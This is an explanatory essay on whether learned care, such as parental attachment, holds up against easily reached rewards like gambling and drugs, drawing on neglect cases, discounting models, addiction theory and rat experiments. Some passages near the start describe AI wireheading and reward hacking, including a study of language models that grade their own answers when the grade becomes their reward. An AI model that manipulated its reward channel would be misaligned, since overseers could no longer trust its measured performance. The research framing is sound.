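# Whether learned care survives an easy competing reward, in people and in AI agents

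## What is meant by learned care, competing reward and access

Parents who love their children sometimes neglect them for a drug, gambling or a phone, while most parents with the same things within reach do not. One explanation is the reward itself and how easy it is to get. Another is the strength of the parent's attachment, or a history of trauma, illness or poverty. Economists of drug policy, psychologists and neuroscientists have each studied part of the problem, and AI safety researchers have worked on a version of it for artificial agents.

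In the early hours of Sunday 1 November 2026, police found three children, one of them a toddler, in a hot car outside the Seminole Classic Casino in Hollywood, Florida. The children had no water or air conditioning. According to WSVN's *3 children found inside car while parents were playing inside casino* (2026), police allege that the parents were inside at a slot machine. The mother told officers she had been in the casino for about 20 minutes, but officers who reviewed the security footage said it was an hour. Paramedics found the children unharmed, and a judge told the father that he faced three counts of child neglect.

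Such incidents are common enough for regulators to count them. In August 2026 the Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board banned a woman from gambling in the state after she left a one-year-old in a car for 2 hours and 41 minutes while she played slot machines (*PA Gaming Control Board Revokes Gambling Privileges from 11 Persons*, 2026). It was 80 degrees Fahrenheit outside. In 2022 the board announced that it had recorded 269 incidents since the start of that year, in which gambling adults had left 441 minors unattended. Neither announcement gives the number of parents who gambled and left their children with a sitter, so the figures cannot show how often gambling leads to neglect.

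The claim under test is that, with care held fixed, access to the competing reward decides whether care continues. If the claim is right, the parents at the Florida casino may love their children as much as the families who drove past it do, and their children would have spent the night in bed had the nearest slot machine been several hours away. Hardly anyone doubts that some parents lapse more often when a reward is easier to reach. The dispute is over whether access decides the outcome or only makes a difference for people whose care was already precarious.

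The same question arises for AI agents that might gain access to their own reward channel. This channel is everything between what an agent does and the reward it receives, including tests, graders, human ratings and the stored score. If access alone determines whether an agent pursues the competing reward, developers have to secure or remove the channel, however good the agent's learned values seem. If strong learned values can keep an agent from pursuing that reward, developers can build on them as a further safeguard.

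### Reward, competing reward and access

In an animal or a person, a reward is an outcome that makes the behaviour before it more likely. In machine learning, it is the number that training uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. Neither definition requires pleasure. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010) includes positive emotion among the marks of a reward, but also lists behavioural marks. Rewards generate approach, produce learning and are the positive outcomes of economic decisions. By these behavioural marks, money and technical artefacts can be rewards, as well as food and sex. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* examines the account of the philosophers Arpaly and Schroeder, who define a reward as whatever triggers a specific sort of learning. This narrower definition, based only on learning, suits the present question because a gambler may keep playing long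 after the game has stopped being fun.

A competing reward is a reward that takes time, money or attention away from whoever is being cared for. Whether a reward competes therefore depends on the circumstances. A parent who plays a slot machine while their child is asleep at a grandparent's house takes no attention away from the child, but may still take money.

Access, short for reward accessibility, is how easily a person can get a reward, given the money, effort, delay, uncertainty and risk involved. In an early attempt to combine such factors in drug policy, *Policies To Achieve Discrimination on the Effective Price of Heroin* (Moore, 1973) counted the money a buyer pays, the purity of the heroin, the harmfulness of whatever dealers have mixed into it, the time it takes to get the drug, and the danger of being robbed, attacked or arrested. The effective price of a reward is the total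 of the money and other burdens involved in getting one unit of it, and access is good when that price is low. These can change separately. For example, a police operation might double the time a buyer spends searching for heroin without changing its dollar price.

Moore pointed out that the effective price may also differ between groups of users, and much of the analysis concerns how policy might affect new and experienced users differently. Someone who knows several dealers has better access than a newcomer on the same street, so distance from a dealer or a casino is only a rough measure of access. In gambling, the certainty of the reward depends on whether the reward is winning or playing, because a slot machine pays out unpredictably but anyone with money to stake can be sure of a turn.

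The most extreme form of access is wireheading, which means getting reward directly at its source and bypassing the activities that normally earn it. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trace the word to experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and ignored natural rewards such as food. In AI, the word covers an agent that manipulates the measurement of its reward instead of doing better at the task. In people, addictive drugs come close to wireheading because they act chemically on the brain's reward circuits. Slot machines and phones work through the senses, like most other rewards, so findings about drugs may not hold for them.

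### How reward can leave a concern behind

Learned care is a lasting concern for another's welfare that past rewards helped to form and that now guides action even when no reward is expected. A sceptic might say that such care is only an indirect way of getting the original reward, so an easier way to get reward should end it at once. Whether this is right depends on whether the care is a means to reward or an end in itself, and experimenters have tested the difference between means and ends in rats.

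*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then gave the rats sugar water together with lithium chloride, which made them ill, so that the sugar lost its appeal. They then offered the rats a lever that produced only the cue. The rats kept pressing it, although they should have stopped if the cue had mattered only as a sign of sugar. This means that the cue had become worth having for itself.

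A standard model of conditioning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, describes how such a value can build up:

V(t + 1) = V(t) + α(R(t) − V(t))

V is the value of the cue, R is the reward that follows it and α is the learning rate. If α is 0.2 and R is 1, V rises from zero to 0.2 after one pairing, 0.36 after two and about 0.89 after ten. Spoiling the sugar on a separate occasion does not change V, because the rule revises V only when the rat meets the cue again. If the rat then sees the cue ten more times without reward, V drops to about 0.10. Rigoli reports that responses also fade in real animals, which is known as extinction, but adds that in ordinary conditioning a response that has faded in one place often returns in another, so the underlying value may survive.

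An animal's learned response to a cue in a cage is very different from a person's concern for a child. Rigoli suggests that people may generalise from many concrete incentives to an abstract one, such as respecting tradition, but calls this explanation speculative. Research on ethical values provides better evidence that learned concerns can last, since people acquire these values mostly in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that values learned through reward, such as caring about dogs, are why most people do not wirehead.

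Human parental care is also not purely learned. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) describes circuits, known mostly from rodents, that can generate caregiving with little or no prior experience. Their hub is the medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus. Damage to it abolishes pup retrieval, grooming and nest building in female rats. Pregnancy hormones remodel these circuits before birth, and experience also shapes them. Repeated exposure to pups can make an indifferent or even aggressive adult rodent care for pups reliably, and the change can last for weeks or months. Hunger can make virgin female mice attack pups, but not if they have already spent time with pups. This is the kind of resistance at issue, because past experience protects care against a competing need. The innate and learned parts of human parental care are hard to separate,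 so a parent who resists a drug is not a clean example of learned care resisting it.

### From a reward to neglect

Caring about someone is different from acting on it, and most data record only the actions. The Pennsylvania regulator noted the minutes and the temperature, which don't show what the woman felt about the child, or even whether she was its mother. Interviews give more direct evidence of feelings. For *Parenting through the eyes of mothers with substance use disorder*, Smith, Davidov and colleagues (2025) interviewed 35 mothers in drug treatment in West Virginia. One said "it wasn't that I cared for the drugs more" and explained that her body had to have them, while her mind and heart wanted her children. Another flushed her methamphetamine away as soon as a test showed she was pregnant. A mother who had stayed off drugs during pregnancy went back to them after the birth because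 she believed she could now harm only herself.

Mothers in treatment have reasons to stress their love when they look back, and some have custody at stake. Still, the last of these accounts is hard to explain as a loss of affection, since the mother's belief about who would be hurt is what changed. A lapse in caregiving is weak evidence about how much a parent cares, so any test that holds care fixed must measure it another way.

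A reward can lead to neglect in three ways. One is displacement, in which the carer is able to look after the child but chooses the competing reward instead. The allegations in Florida fit, since the police account contains no indication that the parents were unable to walk back to the car.

Drug use can disrupt care by competing with it, or by incapacity, when intoxication or withdrawal leaves the carer unable to respond. Meulewaeter, De Pauw and Vanderplasschen (2019), in *Mothering, Substance Use Disorders and Intergenerational Trauma Transmission*, interviewed 23 mothers in drug treatment in Flanders and heard about both. Some mothers had put drug use ahead of their children, and some had found their children's needs too much to bear while under the influence. Sixteen of the 23 also disclosed, without being asked, abuse, neglect or other interpersonal trauma in their own childhoods, so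 for most of the mothers drug use was not the only thing that could have harmed their parenting.

Stress and loss of money can lead to neglect even when the parent is sober and at home. A gambler who has lost the rent money may spend every evening with a child but lack the food and patience to care for them. Smith and colleagues warn that poverty, mental illness and partner violence often accompany drug use and are hard to separate from its effects; a little over half of the mothers they interviewed had household incomes below $25,000. They also cite studies in which parents with substance use disorders generally gave their children appropriate care. According to *Specification of Change Mechanisms in Pregnant Smokers for Malleable Target Identification*, an infant's signals, which are normally rewarding, may instead cause stress in a mother with an addiction and so make relapse more likely.

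Only displacement is directly relevant to the claim, because it is the only route in which the carer chooses between the child and the reward. In practice, the routes overlap. A parent who takes a sedating drug knowing that the baby will wake within the hour has first displaced care and then become incapable of it. Official statistics on neglect rarely record which route led to it. If neglect falls after heroin becomes scarce, fewer parents may be choosing the drug over the child, but fewer may also be intoxicated, and some may have more money left for food.

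Care is also hard to hold fixed, because the reward may change it. *Prenatal Substance Exposure* describes a model in which drug use affects the brain's reward system and makes time with a child less rewarding to the parent. If that model is right, long access to a drug could weaken care itself, and a parent who chooses the drug after five years of use is not making the same choice as in the first week. Access would still be the original cause, but it would act by weakening the attachment rather than by offering a reward that outweighs an attachment that is still strong.

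### What would confirm the claim, and what would count against it

Changing access alone would confirm that it affects care if care changed as a result. Lapses in care should become rarer when the reward becomes slower, more expensive or riskier to get, and more frequent when it becomes easier to get. The change in access also has to come from outside the family. If a father moves away from a casino to stop gambling, any improvement in his care might come from the traits that led him to move rather than from the reduced access.

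Africa and Ting built a test of this form for language models. In two of their training conditions, a model answers a question and then grades its own answer. The instructions are the same in both, but in one condition the grade becomes the model's reward, and in the other an outside measure sets the reward instead. A difference in grading between the two can then be attributed to the model's control over its reward. Researchers cannot run the equivalent experiment on families, so the human evidence has to come from drug shortages, new casinos and price changes, each of which may also alter policing, jobs or household income.

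The claim would be weaker if care stayed the same when access changed, or if differences between carers led to very different outcomes under equal access. Rats provide an example of the second. *What can challenging reproductive contexts tell us about the rat's maternal behavior?* (Agrati and Uriarte, 2023) describes mothers that become sexually receptive within a day of giving birth. Experimenters let these mothers choose between staying near their pups and staying near a male, but prevented physical contact with either. Undisturbed mothers preferred the pups. First-time mothers preferred the male if the experimenters had weakened their maternal motivation by limiting their time with the litter. Both groups had the same access, and the strength of care reversed the choice. The experiment did not test what happens when the male is easier to reach than the pups, so access could still matter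 a great deal for both groups.

Researchers need to measure a parent's care for the child and access to the competing reward before they know the outcome. Otherwise they can explain any lapse afterwards, either by inferring that the parent's attachment was weak or by inferring that the reward was too easy to get. They could tell these explanations apart by assessing parents' attachment before a casino opens nearby and then tracking how well the children are cared for.

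## How price, delay and reliability settle a choice between rewards

To predict how a new casino will affect parents whose attachment to their children is already known, a researcher needs a theory that compares care and gambling on one scale. Psychologists and behavioural economists have such a theory, based mostly on experiments with animals and on people's choices between sums of money. It treats care and gambling as rewards and assumes that every obstacle lowers a reward's value. Many parents would reject that description of their care, and they may be right, but the theory makes definite predictions about what happens when access to a reward changes.

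### How behaviour divides between two rewards

In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein put hungry pigeons in a chamber with two keys to peck. Each key paid out food on a variable-interval schedule, in which a peck earns food only after an unpredictable wait with a fixed average length. Pecking one key had no effect on the other. Reed and Kaplan (2019) sum up the result in the phrase "behavior matches reinforcement". Written as an equation, the matching law is:

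B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of pecks on the two keys, and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of rewards the pigeon gets from them. If the left key gives 40 rewards an hour and the right key gives 20, the pigeon makes about two-thirds of its pecks on the left.

An animal that matches does not always do as well as it could. Prelec (1982) compared matching with maximising and found that the evidence strongly favoured matching, because the subjects seemed not to respond to how much reward a little more effort on either side would add. Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, describes an experiment that he and Herrnstein arranged so that matching would produce the lowest possible rate of reward. The subjects moved towards matching anyway, and their rate of reward fell. This drift, called melioration, means moving towards whichever option gives more reward at the moment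 and ignoring how that affects the later rewards from all the options.

### Delay and uncertainty

Herrnstein's pigeons got their food as soon as a peck earned it. Most of the rewards of looking after a child come later, so the theory needs a rule for waiting. The usual one is hyperbolic delay discounting:

V = A / (1 + kD)

V is the present value of the reward, A is its value if received immediately, D is the delay and k is the person's discount rate. A larger k means more impatience. Researchers usually estimate k by asking people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. *Learned self-regulation in top-level managers through neurobiofeedback training improves decision making* used a questionnaire with 27 such choices.

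Suppose a parent is choosing between caring for their child this evening and taking a drug. Care leads to a good morning with a child who has slept safely, which is worth 100 but is 10 hours away. The drug is worth 40 and is available now. If the discount rate k is 0.2 per hour, care is worth 100 / (1 + 0.2 × 10), or 33.3, at the moment of choosing. The drug has no delay and keeps its full value of 40, so the parent chooses it, although the morning is worth two and a half times as much before discounting.

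If the drug is five hours away and the child's morning is still 10 hours off, the drug's value drops to 40 / (1 + 0.2 × 5), or 20, and the parent chooses care. The parent's concern for the child has not changed. Any delay longer than one hour would have been enough, since the two values are equal when the drug is one hour away.

Uncertainty has a similar formula:

V = A / (1 + hθ), where θ = (1 − p) / p

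Here p is the probability of getting the reward, θ is the odds against getting it, and h measures how strongly the person dislikes uncertainty. If the dealer turns up half the time, p is 0.5 and θ is 1. With h at 1, the drug is again worth 20 and care wins. Care would also win if the dealer turned up a little less often than five times in six.

*Comparison of probabilistic choice models in humans* credits the odds-against formula to the psychologist Howard Rachlin and colleagues, who proposed that a small chance of a reward works like a long wait for it. Later studies cast doubt on whether the two are equivalent. A parent may therefore tolerate an unreliable dealer better than a distant one, or the reverse, so a researcher would have to measure k and h separately.

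A one-off comparison makes the outcome look more clear-cut than matching would. If the parent faced the same choice every evening and divided the evenings in proportion to present value, care would get 45 per cent of them with the drug within reach and 62.5 per cent with the five-hour obstacle. Access to the drug would change how often the parent chose care, but would not fully determine the choice. It matters to the child which account is closer to the truth, because under matching the child may be safe on most nights and alone on the others.

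### Why preferences reverse

The parent's preference also depends on when they consider the choice. If they look at the same evening from five hours earlier, care is 15 hours away and worth 25, while the drug is five hours away and worth 20. The two values are equal at 30 when the drug is about 1.7 hours away:

100 / (1 + 0.2(10 + t)) = 40 / (1 + 0.2t), so t = 5/3

The parent prefers care until the last 1.7 hours, when they prefer the drug. A parent who expects this change has a reason to act before it comes (self-binding), for example by giving someone else the money or the car keys.

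Standard economic theory uses exponential discounting, in which a reward loses a constant percentage of its value for each unit of waiting, so preferences do not reverse as the rewards get closer. At a continuous rate of 0.1 per hour, care is worth 36.8 when the drug is immediately available and worth 40. Five hours earlier, care is worth 22.3 and the drug 24.3. The drug is worth more however early the parent compares them, so this parent would never want to lock it away. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* describes an experiment in which hyperbolic curves fitted individual people's choices significantly better than exponential ones, for both delays and odds. Those choices were about money, and a parent may not discount care for a child at the same rate.

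Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, adds sudden appetite to hyperbolic discounting as a possible cause of reversal. A drug or strong emotion can arouse this appetite, and people often fail to foresee it. In the example, the drug might be worth 25 to the parent at noon and 40 when they see it. Distance would then also protect care by keeping the drug out of sight.

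### From one parent to a demand curve

The result depends as much on the parent as on the drug. The table keeps the drug at 40 and varies k and the strength of care.

| Value of care if immediate | k per hour | Value of care now, 10 hours ahead | Delay at which the drug stops winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 50.0 | None needed |
| 130 | 0.2 | 43.3 | None needed |
| 100 | 0.2 | 33.3 | 1 hour |
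| 100 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 2.8 hours |
| 50 | 0.2 | 16.7 | 7 hours |

Two of these parents choose care even when the drug is available immediately, one because they are more patient and the other because they care more. For the last two parents, care has the same low value at the moment of choosing, for one because they are impatient and for the other because they care little. The parent who cares little needs an obstacle two and a half times as long, because impatience also lowers the drug's value once there is any wait for it, and weak care does not. When care is worth 100, a four-hour obstacle is enough for any parent, however impatient, because the ratio of the drug's delay to care's delay then equals the ratio of the drug's value to care's value.

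Of these five parents, three would choose the drug if it were at hand, two if it were two hours away, one if it were five hours away and none if it were eight. Plotting these numbers against the hours gives a demand curve, which shows how consumption of a reward falls as its effective price rises. A price in money has the same effect. If the drug cost the third parent money worth 7 units to them, its net value would fall to 33, slightly below the value of care.

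Elasticity is how much consumption responds to price, and demand is inelastic if a 1 per cent rise in price reduces consumption by less than 1 per cent. *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (Hogarth, 2020) reports that people with more severe dependence show greater economic demand for the drug. A price rise that protects an occasional user's child by reducing the parent's drug use may therefore do little for the child of a heavily dependent user.

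The model thus supports the claim that easy access determines the choice only for parents within a certain range. It makes no difference to the first two parents, but a single hour is enough to change the third parent's choice. Measurements are needed to find out how many real parents resemble each row.

### How repeated use changes the values

So far the values 100 and 40 have stayed fixed, but using a drug may change its value. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, learning stops once the prediction error, the gap between actual and expected reward, reaches zero.

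Keiflin and Janak (2015), in *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction*, explain a later version, temporal-difference learning, which calculates the error from moment to moment. Leaving out discounting, the two steps are:

δ = R + V(new) − V(old)

V(old) ← V(old) + ηδ

V(old) is the value of the situation the learner has just left, V(new) is the value of the one it has entered, R is any reward received on the way, δ is the prediction error and η is the learning rate. Because a valuable new situation raises the prediction error, as a reward does, value spreads backwards from the reward to the things that lead to it. A dealer's street and the walk there can both become attractive in this way.

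The firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain seems to track δ. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes recordings from macaques in which 55 to 80 per cent of these neurons fired more when a reward was unexpected, fired less when an expected reward did not come, and did not change their firing when a reward was fully expected.

The neuroscientist David Redish built a theory of addiction on this finding in 2004. As Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, points out, cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whatever the user expected. He therefore changed the error signal:

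δ = max(R + V(new) − V(old) + D, D)

D is the dopamine surge that the drug itself produces. δ never falls below D, however high V(old) is, so the drug always registers as better than expected and its value keeps rising.

Suppose each use in the worked example adds 1 to the drug's value, which starts at 40. The five-hour obstacle halves that value, and the value of care stays at 33.3. After 26 uses the drug is worth 66 at hand and 33 behind the obstacle, so care is still worth more. After 27 uses the drug is worth 33.5 behind the obstacle, which is more than care, so the obstacle stops protecting the child after the first month. If this is how addiction works, reducing access helps most when it comes early.

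In Redish's simulations, the chance of choosing the drug depended on the size of the alternative reward as well as on past use, and he did not conclude that the drug must always win. Raising the cost of each choice from zero to 0.2 in the model's units reduced choices of a natural reward by about 30 per cent and choices of the drug by about 16 per cent. He also thought it "highly unlikely" that a drug's value grows without limit, and showed that his main results held if dopamine became slightly less effective with each dose.

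#### The blocking experiments

Redish's model predicts that a cue for a drug should never block learning about another cue, which experimenters could test in rats. Blocking occurs when an animal has already learned that a tone predicts food and the experimenter adds a light to the tone. The animal learns little about the light, because the food is no surprise and the prediction error is zero. Keiflin and Janak describe an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons just as the expected sugar arrived, and the rats did learn about the second cue. An artificial burst of dopamine can therefore produce learning, as the theory requires, and the model's prediction follows if drugs supply such a burst with every dose.

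The evidence is mixed and on balance unfavourable to Redish. *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders as a possible factor* reports a test on 134 rats that received either food or nicotine. With food, a blocked cue supported less lever pressing than an unblocked one (ratios of 0.59 and 0.69). With nicotine there was no significant difference, as Redish had predicted, but a missing difference is weaker evidence than a positive finding. In *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*, Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009) cite an experiment by Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler in which blocking did occur with cocaine, and state that Redish's prediction had proved wrong.

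In *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026) trained mice to work for a fatty drink, for cocaine or for direct stimulation of their dopamine neurons. As the mice learned, their dopamine response to receiving the drink disappeared, but their response to cocaine and to stimulation persisted, which fits the first half of Redish's theory. However, the mice differed widely in which reward they preferred, so a persistent dopamine signal did not lead every mouse to the same choice.

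The second half of the theory is that the persistent signal inflates the value of drug cues in particular. Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, tested this by recording from single dopamine neurons while rats heard one tone for sugar, another for the opioid remifentanil and a third for nothing. The neurons responded equally to the sugar and opioid tones, although the rats would work harder for the opioid. In rats previously exposed to opioids, the neurons responded more strongly to every tone than in unexposed rats. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that opioids amplify the response to reward cues in general. If that also happens in people, stronger responses to drug cues would not necessarily favour the drug over other rewards, because a parent's response to those rewards might grow as well.

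#### Repairs to the model

Dezfouli and colleagues kept Redish's surge but added a baseline against which the brain judges all rewards, and made that baseline rise with drug use. The drug's value then stops growing and eventually declines, and blocking can occur. Natural rewards, including time with a child, also lose value because they are judged against the higher baseline.

*Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2013) models the brain as valuing an action at several levels, from an abstract plan down to trained movements. The drug adds a bias each time value passes down a level. When punishment follows the drug in the simulation, the abstract level correctly learns to give the drug a negative value, but the habit level still gives it a positive one. This would explain how a mother can sincerely want to stop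 and still find herself at the dealer's door.

Studies of human choice do not give the habit explanation enough support. *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards underpins vulnerability* reviews experiments that resemble the one with spoiled sugar water. Participants chose between a drug and another reward. The researchers then made the drug less appealing, for example by letting people have their fill or by showing health warnings, and tested the choice again without giving out either reward. People chose the drug less often, which would not have happened if their choices were purely habitual. In the four studies that checked, people with severe dependence were no less sensitive to the drug's loss of value than others. Laboratory choices may differ from those people make when buying drugs, but these results suggest that dependent people still weigh what the drug is worth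 to them.

Gambling is a further difficulty for Redish's model, which, as *Disordered gambling* points out, implies that only drugs can produce addiction. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* suggests a possible solution. An unpredictable reward never becomes fully expected, so prediction errors continue and may keep the cue's value from settling. Uncertainty would then have two opposite effects. Doubt about whether the casino is open would lower the value of going, as the odds-against formula implies, while doubt about whether the next spin will win might keep the gambler playing.

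### Rational addiction and disordered choice

In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed that addicts maximise their own welfare over time. In their theory of rational addiction, people have stable preferences, discount the future exponentially and know that consuming more today will make them want more tomorrow. Someone who discounts heavily may consume anyway. Under this theory, a parent who uses a drug every evening has considered the later harms, including caring less well for the child, and has judged the drug worth it.

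Ainslie objects that if the preference for a drug were stable, as Becker and Murphy assume, only an eventual harm to evolutionary fitness would distinguish an addiction from any other goal. He proposes that addictive rewards differ from others because people prefer them only temporarily. His account explains more easily than Becker and Murphy's why many addicts flush a drug away in the morning and buy it again in the evening.

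Heyman places addiction between compulsion and rational planning. In his view, an addict chooses the best of the options at hand each time, but the choices add up to a bad result. In the worked example, suppose each evening with the drug lowers the value of both options by 2 units on all later evenings, because money runs short and the child grows wary. After ten evenings the drug is worth 20 and care 13.3. The drug is still the better choice that evening, as it was on every earlier one, but a parent who had never started would still be getting 33.3 from care. To stop choosing the drug, the parent has to compare whole ways of living instead of single evenings.

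Heyman's evidence is mostly about quitting. He uses an American survey that recruited more than 42,000 people and asked those who had ever been dependent on a drug how long the dependence had lasted. Half of the people dependent on cocaine had stopped using it at clinically significant levels within four years. The figure was six years for cannabis and sixteen for alcohol. The share of remaining addicts who quit each year was roughly constant, however long they had been dependent. This fits poorly with Redish's account, because a drug whose value rises with every use should become harder to quit. The findings are also only partly reassuring about parents, since four years is most of a young child's life.

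People who quit often said that they wanted to be better parents or to regain their families' respect, and unmarried people stayed addicted longer. Heyman takes this as a sign that ordinary considerations influence addicts' choices. He acknowledges that surveys can miss people who never recover. A milder addiction may also make it easier both to quit and to keep a family. The reasons people gave are at least consistent with care eventually growing strong enough to outweigh the addiction.

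The theories differ about what happens when access changes:

- **Rational addiction** implies that users respond more to a permanent price rise than to a temporary one, and that they may cut down in advance if they know it is coming. Parents would use the drug less and might neglect their children less, but would count themselves worse off. They would have no wish to limit their own access.
- **Redish's model** implies that a higher price reduces use at every stage but works less well the more often someone has taken the drug. He expected rewards for abstaining, such as vouchers, to be most effective early on. Two parents facing the same price could behave differently because one had easier access five years ago.
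- **Heyman's account** implies that change remains possible at any stage, and that a better alternative or a wider frame can work as well as a higher price. The return of a child from foster care might end a parent's drug use even if the dealer still lived next door.

Evidence that price rises reduce neglect would fit all of these accounts. They differ on which parents respond, how soon, and whether those parents welcome the higher price, so a test has to record the parents' past use and their own wishes as well as the price.

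### Whether care is on the scale at all

Every theory so far assumes that care is one of the rewards being compared. *Pleasure and Addiction* quotes Ainslie's version, that a person must choose the option with the greatest expected reward "of all those she considers", and discusses it as the core of choice models of addiction. But care can also affect which options a person considers. A father holding a toddler's hand beside a busy road doesn't consider the message on his phone until they have crossed, so he doesn't weigh it against the child's safety.

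Care of this kind is a commitment that rules out some options in advance, so the price of those options does not affect what the person does. If most parental care is like this, the worked example misdescribes most parents. They would not be staying with the child because 50 is more than 40, and making the drug cheaper or quicker to get would not make them more likely to leave.

A defender of the weighing theory can reply that a commitment is just a very large value. If care has a value of 1,000 in the example, the parent will choose it over the drug at any delay or price, and there is no need for a separate kind of motive. But if a theorist may raise the value of care whenever a parent resists and lower it whenever a parent lapses, no behaviour can count against the theory.

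A better reply derives something like a commitment from the discounting formula itself. Suppose the parent treats tonight's choice as deciding the next two nights as well, because someone who gives in tonight will probably give in tomorrow. With the nights 24 hours apart, the three mornings of care are worth 33.3, 12.8 and 7.9 now, or 54.1 in total. The three doses are worth 40, 6.9 and 3.8, or 50.7 in total. The parent therefore chooses care, although the drug would be worth more if the parent considered tonight alone. Such a parent seems to follow a rule but is still choosing the larger total reward. The parent would break the rule if the drug became attractive enough or if there were a convincing reason to treat tonight as an exception.

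It is hard to tell these possibilities apart from interviews. The West Virginia mother who went back to drugs after her baby was born may have been weighing the harm to the baby, which was no longer a factor after the birth. She could just as well have committed to not harming the baby and thought the commitment no longer applied.

A more informative study would measure parents' attachment first, then follow the same parents through several levels of access to the competing reward. If they are weighing rewards, each parent should switch to the competing reward once it is easy enough to get, and that switching point should shift when the reward grows. A committed parent should have no switching point. The study would have to follow individuals, because a town with some committed parents and some who hardly care could produce the same smooth demand curve as a town where every parent weighs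 rewards.

A parent who values care very highly could look committed if the competing reward never came close to that value. Researchers could tell high value from commitment by watching what happens when care becomes less rewarding, as it does in the weeks when a baby cries for hours and gives little in return. If the competing reward stays as easy to get, parents who weigh rewards should come closer to lapsing in those weeks, and some should lapse. Committed parents who are not too exhausted to cope should be no more likely to leave the baby than before.

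## Animal experiments and brain implants in which access was controlled

Researchers can set how many times a rat has to press a lever for cocaine, how long it then waits, and whether it gets a shock along the way. This lets them change access while the animal and both rewards stay the same. They have no such control over how far a family lives from a casino. The weakness of these experiments is that most use a minute with another rat or a sip of sweet water as a stand-in for care, and only a few use a mother and her pups.

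### Company against heroin, methamphetamine and cocaine

Marco Venniro led the best-known experiments, at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA). *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* (Nader, 2021) describes the procedure. Over six sessions, each rat learned to press a lever within 60 seconds of a light coming on. The press started a 20-second tone and then opened a door to a partner, and the two rats had 60 seconds together before the door closed. The experimenters then taught the rat to press for an intravenous dose of methamphetamine or heroin. Finally, they offered both rewards for one press each, but the rat could have only one at a time.

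The rats chose the partner more than 90 per cent of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine, according to NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019). In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Venniro and colleagues report that the result did not depend on the rats' sex, the drug, the dose or whether the rats lived with others. They also gave each rat an addiction score modelled on psychiatric criteria for people. The measures included how hard a rat would work for the drug and whether it kept pressing despite brief electric shocks (NIDA, 2018). Rats with high scores gave up the drug for company just as rats with low scores did.

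The experimenters then delayed the rats' access to company or punished them for choosing it. When the delay was long enough or the punishment severe enough, rats began to choose the drug. The addiction score did not predict which rats would switch.

The rats, the drug and the partner were the same as before, so the change in access must have caused the switch. The experimenters changed access to the partner, while the drug stayed one press away throughout. The human equivalent is a parent whose child is staying with a grandparent, but the claim about parents is mostly about access to the casino. If rats simply compare the two rewards, it should not matter which one becomes harder to get.

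Making some drugs harder to get seems to lead rats to choose company more often. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* (Kearns, 2025) describes an experiment in which the number of presses required for either cocaine or company rose from 1 to 15 while the other stayed at 1. For every 10 per cent increase in the presses required for one, the rats took roughly 2 to 4 per cent more of the other, so the two were partial substitutes. In another experiment, cocaine and company were again substitutes, but heroin and company were independent of each other. This suggests that requiring more presses for cocaine would lead some rats to choose company instead, while requiring more for heroin would mainly reduce how much heroin they took.

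In 2021 Venniro's laboratory repeated the choice test with cocaine, and company again protected rats of both sexes against the drug. NIDA's *Hot Off the Press* (2021) reports that the rats began to differ from one another when the experimenters delayed both rewards, delayed company alone, or required more presses for company. The weighing theory predicts this if the rats value company to different degrees. When company requires only one press, nearly all of them choose it, so the differences don't show. When it requires more, only some switch to cocaine.

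Venniro's team gave a reason to expect less protection in people. In a passage that HMP Global Learning Network quotes, they wrote that people value "a stake in conventional life" more than a companion's presence at any one moment, and that such a stake is less immediate and concrete than a drug. Much of what parents get from a child also comes late, so parents may be closer than the rats in the basic experiment to the point at which rats began to switch to the drug.

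#### Choosing to stop and having to stop

Some of the rats stopped taking methamphetamine because they kept choosing company, and others because the experimenters withheld the drug. The table shows about how many times rats in each group later pressed for methamphetamine in a 30-minute test, according to NIDA.

| Group | Day 1 without the drug | Day 15 | Day 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug withheld, females | 25 | 38 | 38 |
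| Drug withheld, males | 15 | 35 | 32 |
| Company chosen, females | 19 | 20 | 27 |
| Company chosen, males | 20 | 21 | 25 |

The rats took no drug while the experimenters withheld it, but their readiness to seek it grew during that time. Researchers call this the incubation of craving, and the rats that had chosen company showed no clear sign of it. If people respond the same way, closing a casino would protect a gambler's child while it stayed closed, but the first weeks after it reopened could be worse than the weeks before it closed.

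#### How few choices the rats had

The procedure may exaggerate the appeal of company. In the original experiment, Nader notes, people put both rats back in their chambers by hand after every meeting. *Operant Social Reward Decreases Incubation of Heroin Craving*, by Venniro, Russell and colleagues, later introduced the laboratory's fully automated version, in which a screen limited contact between the rats. Rats in that study again gave up heroin for company.

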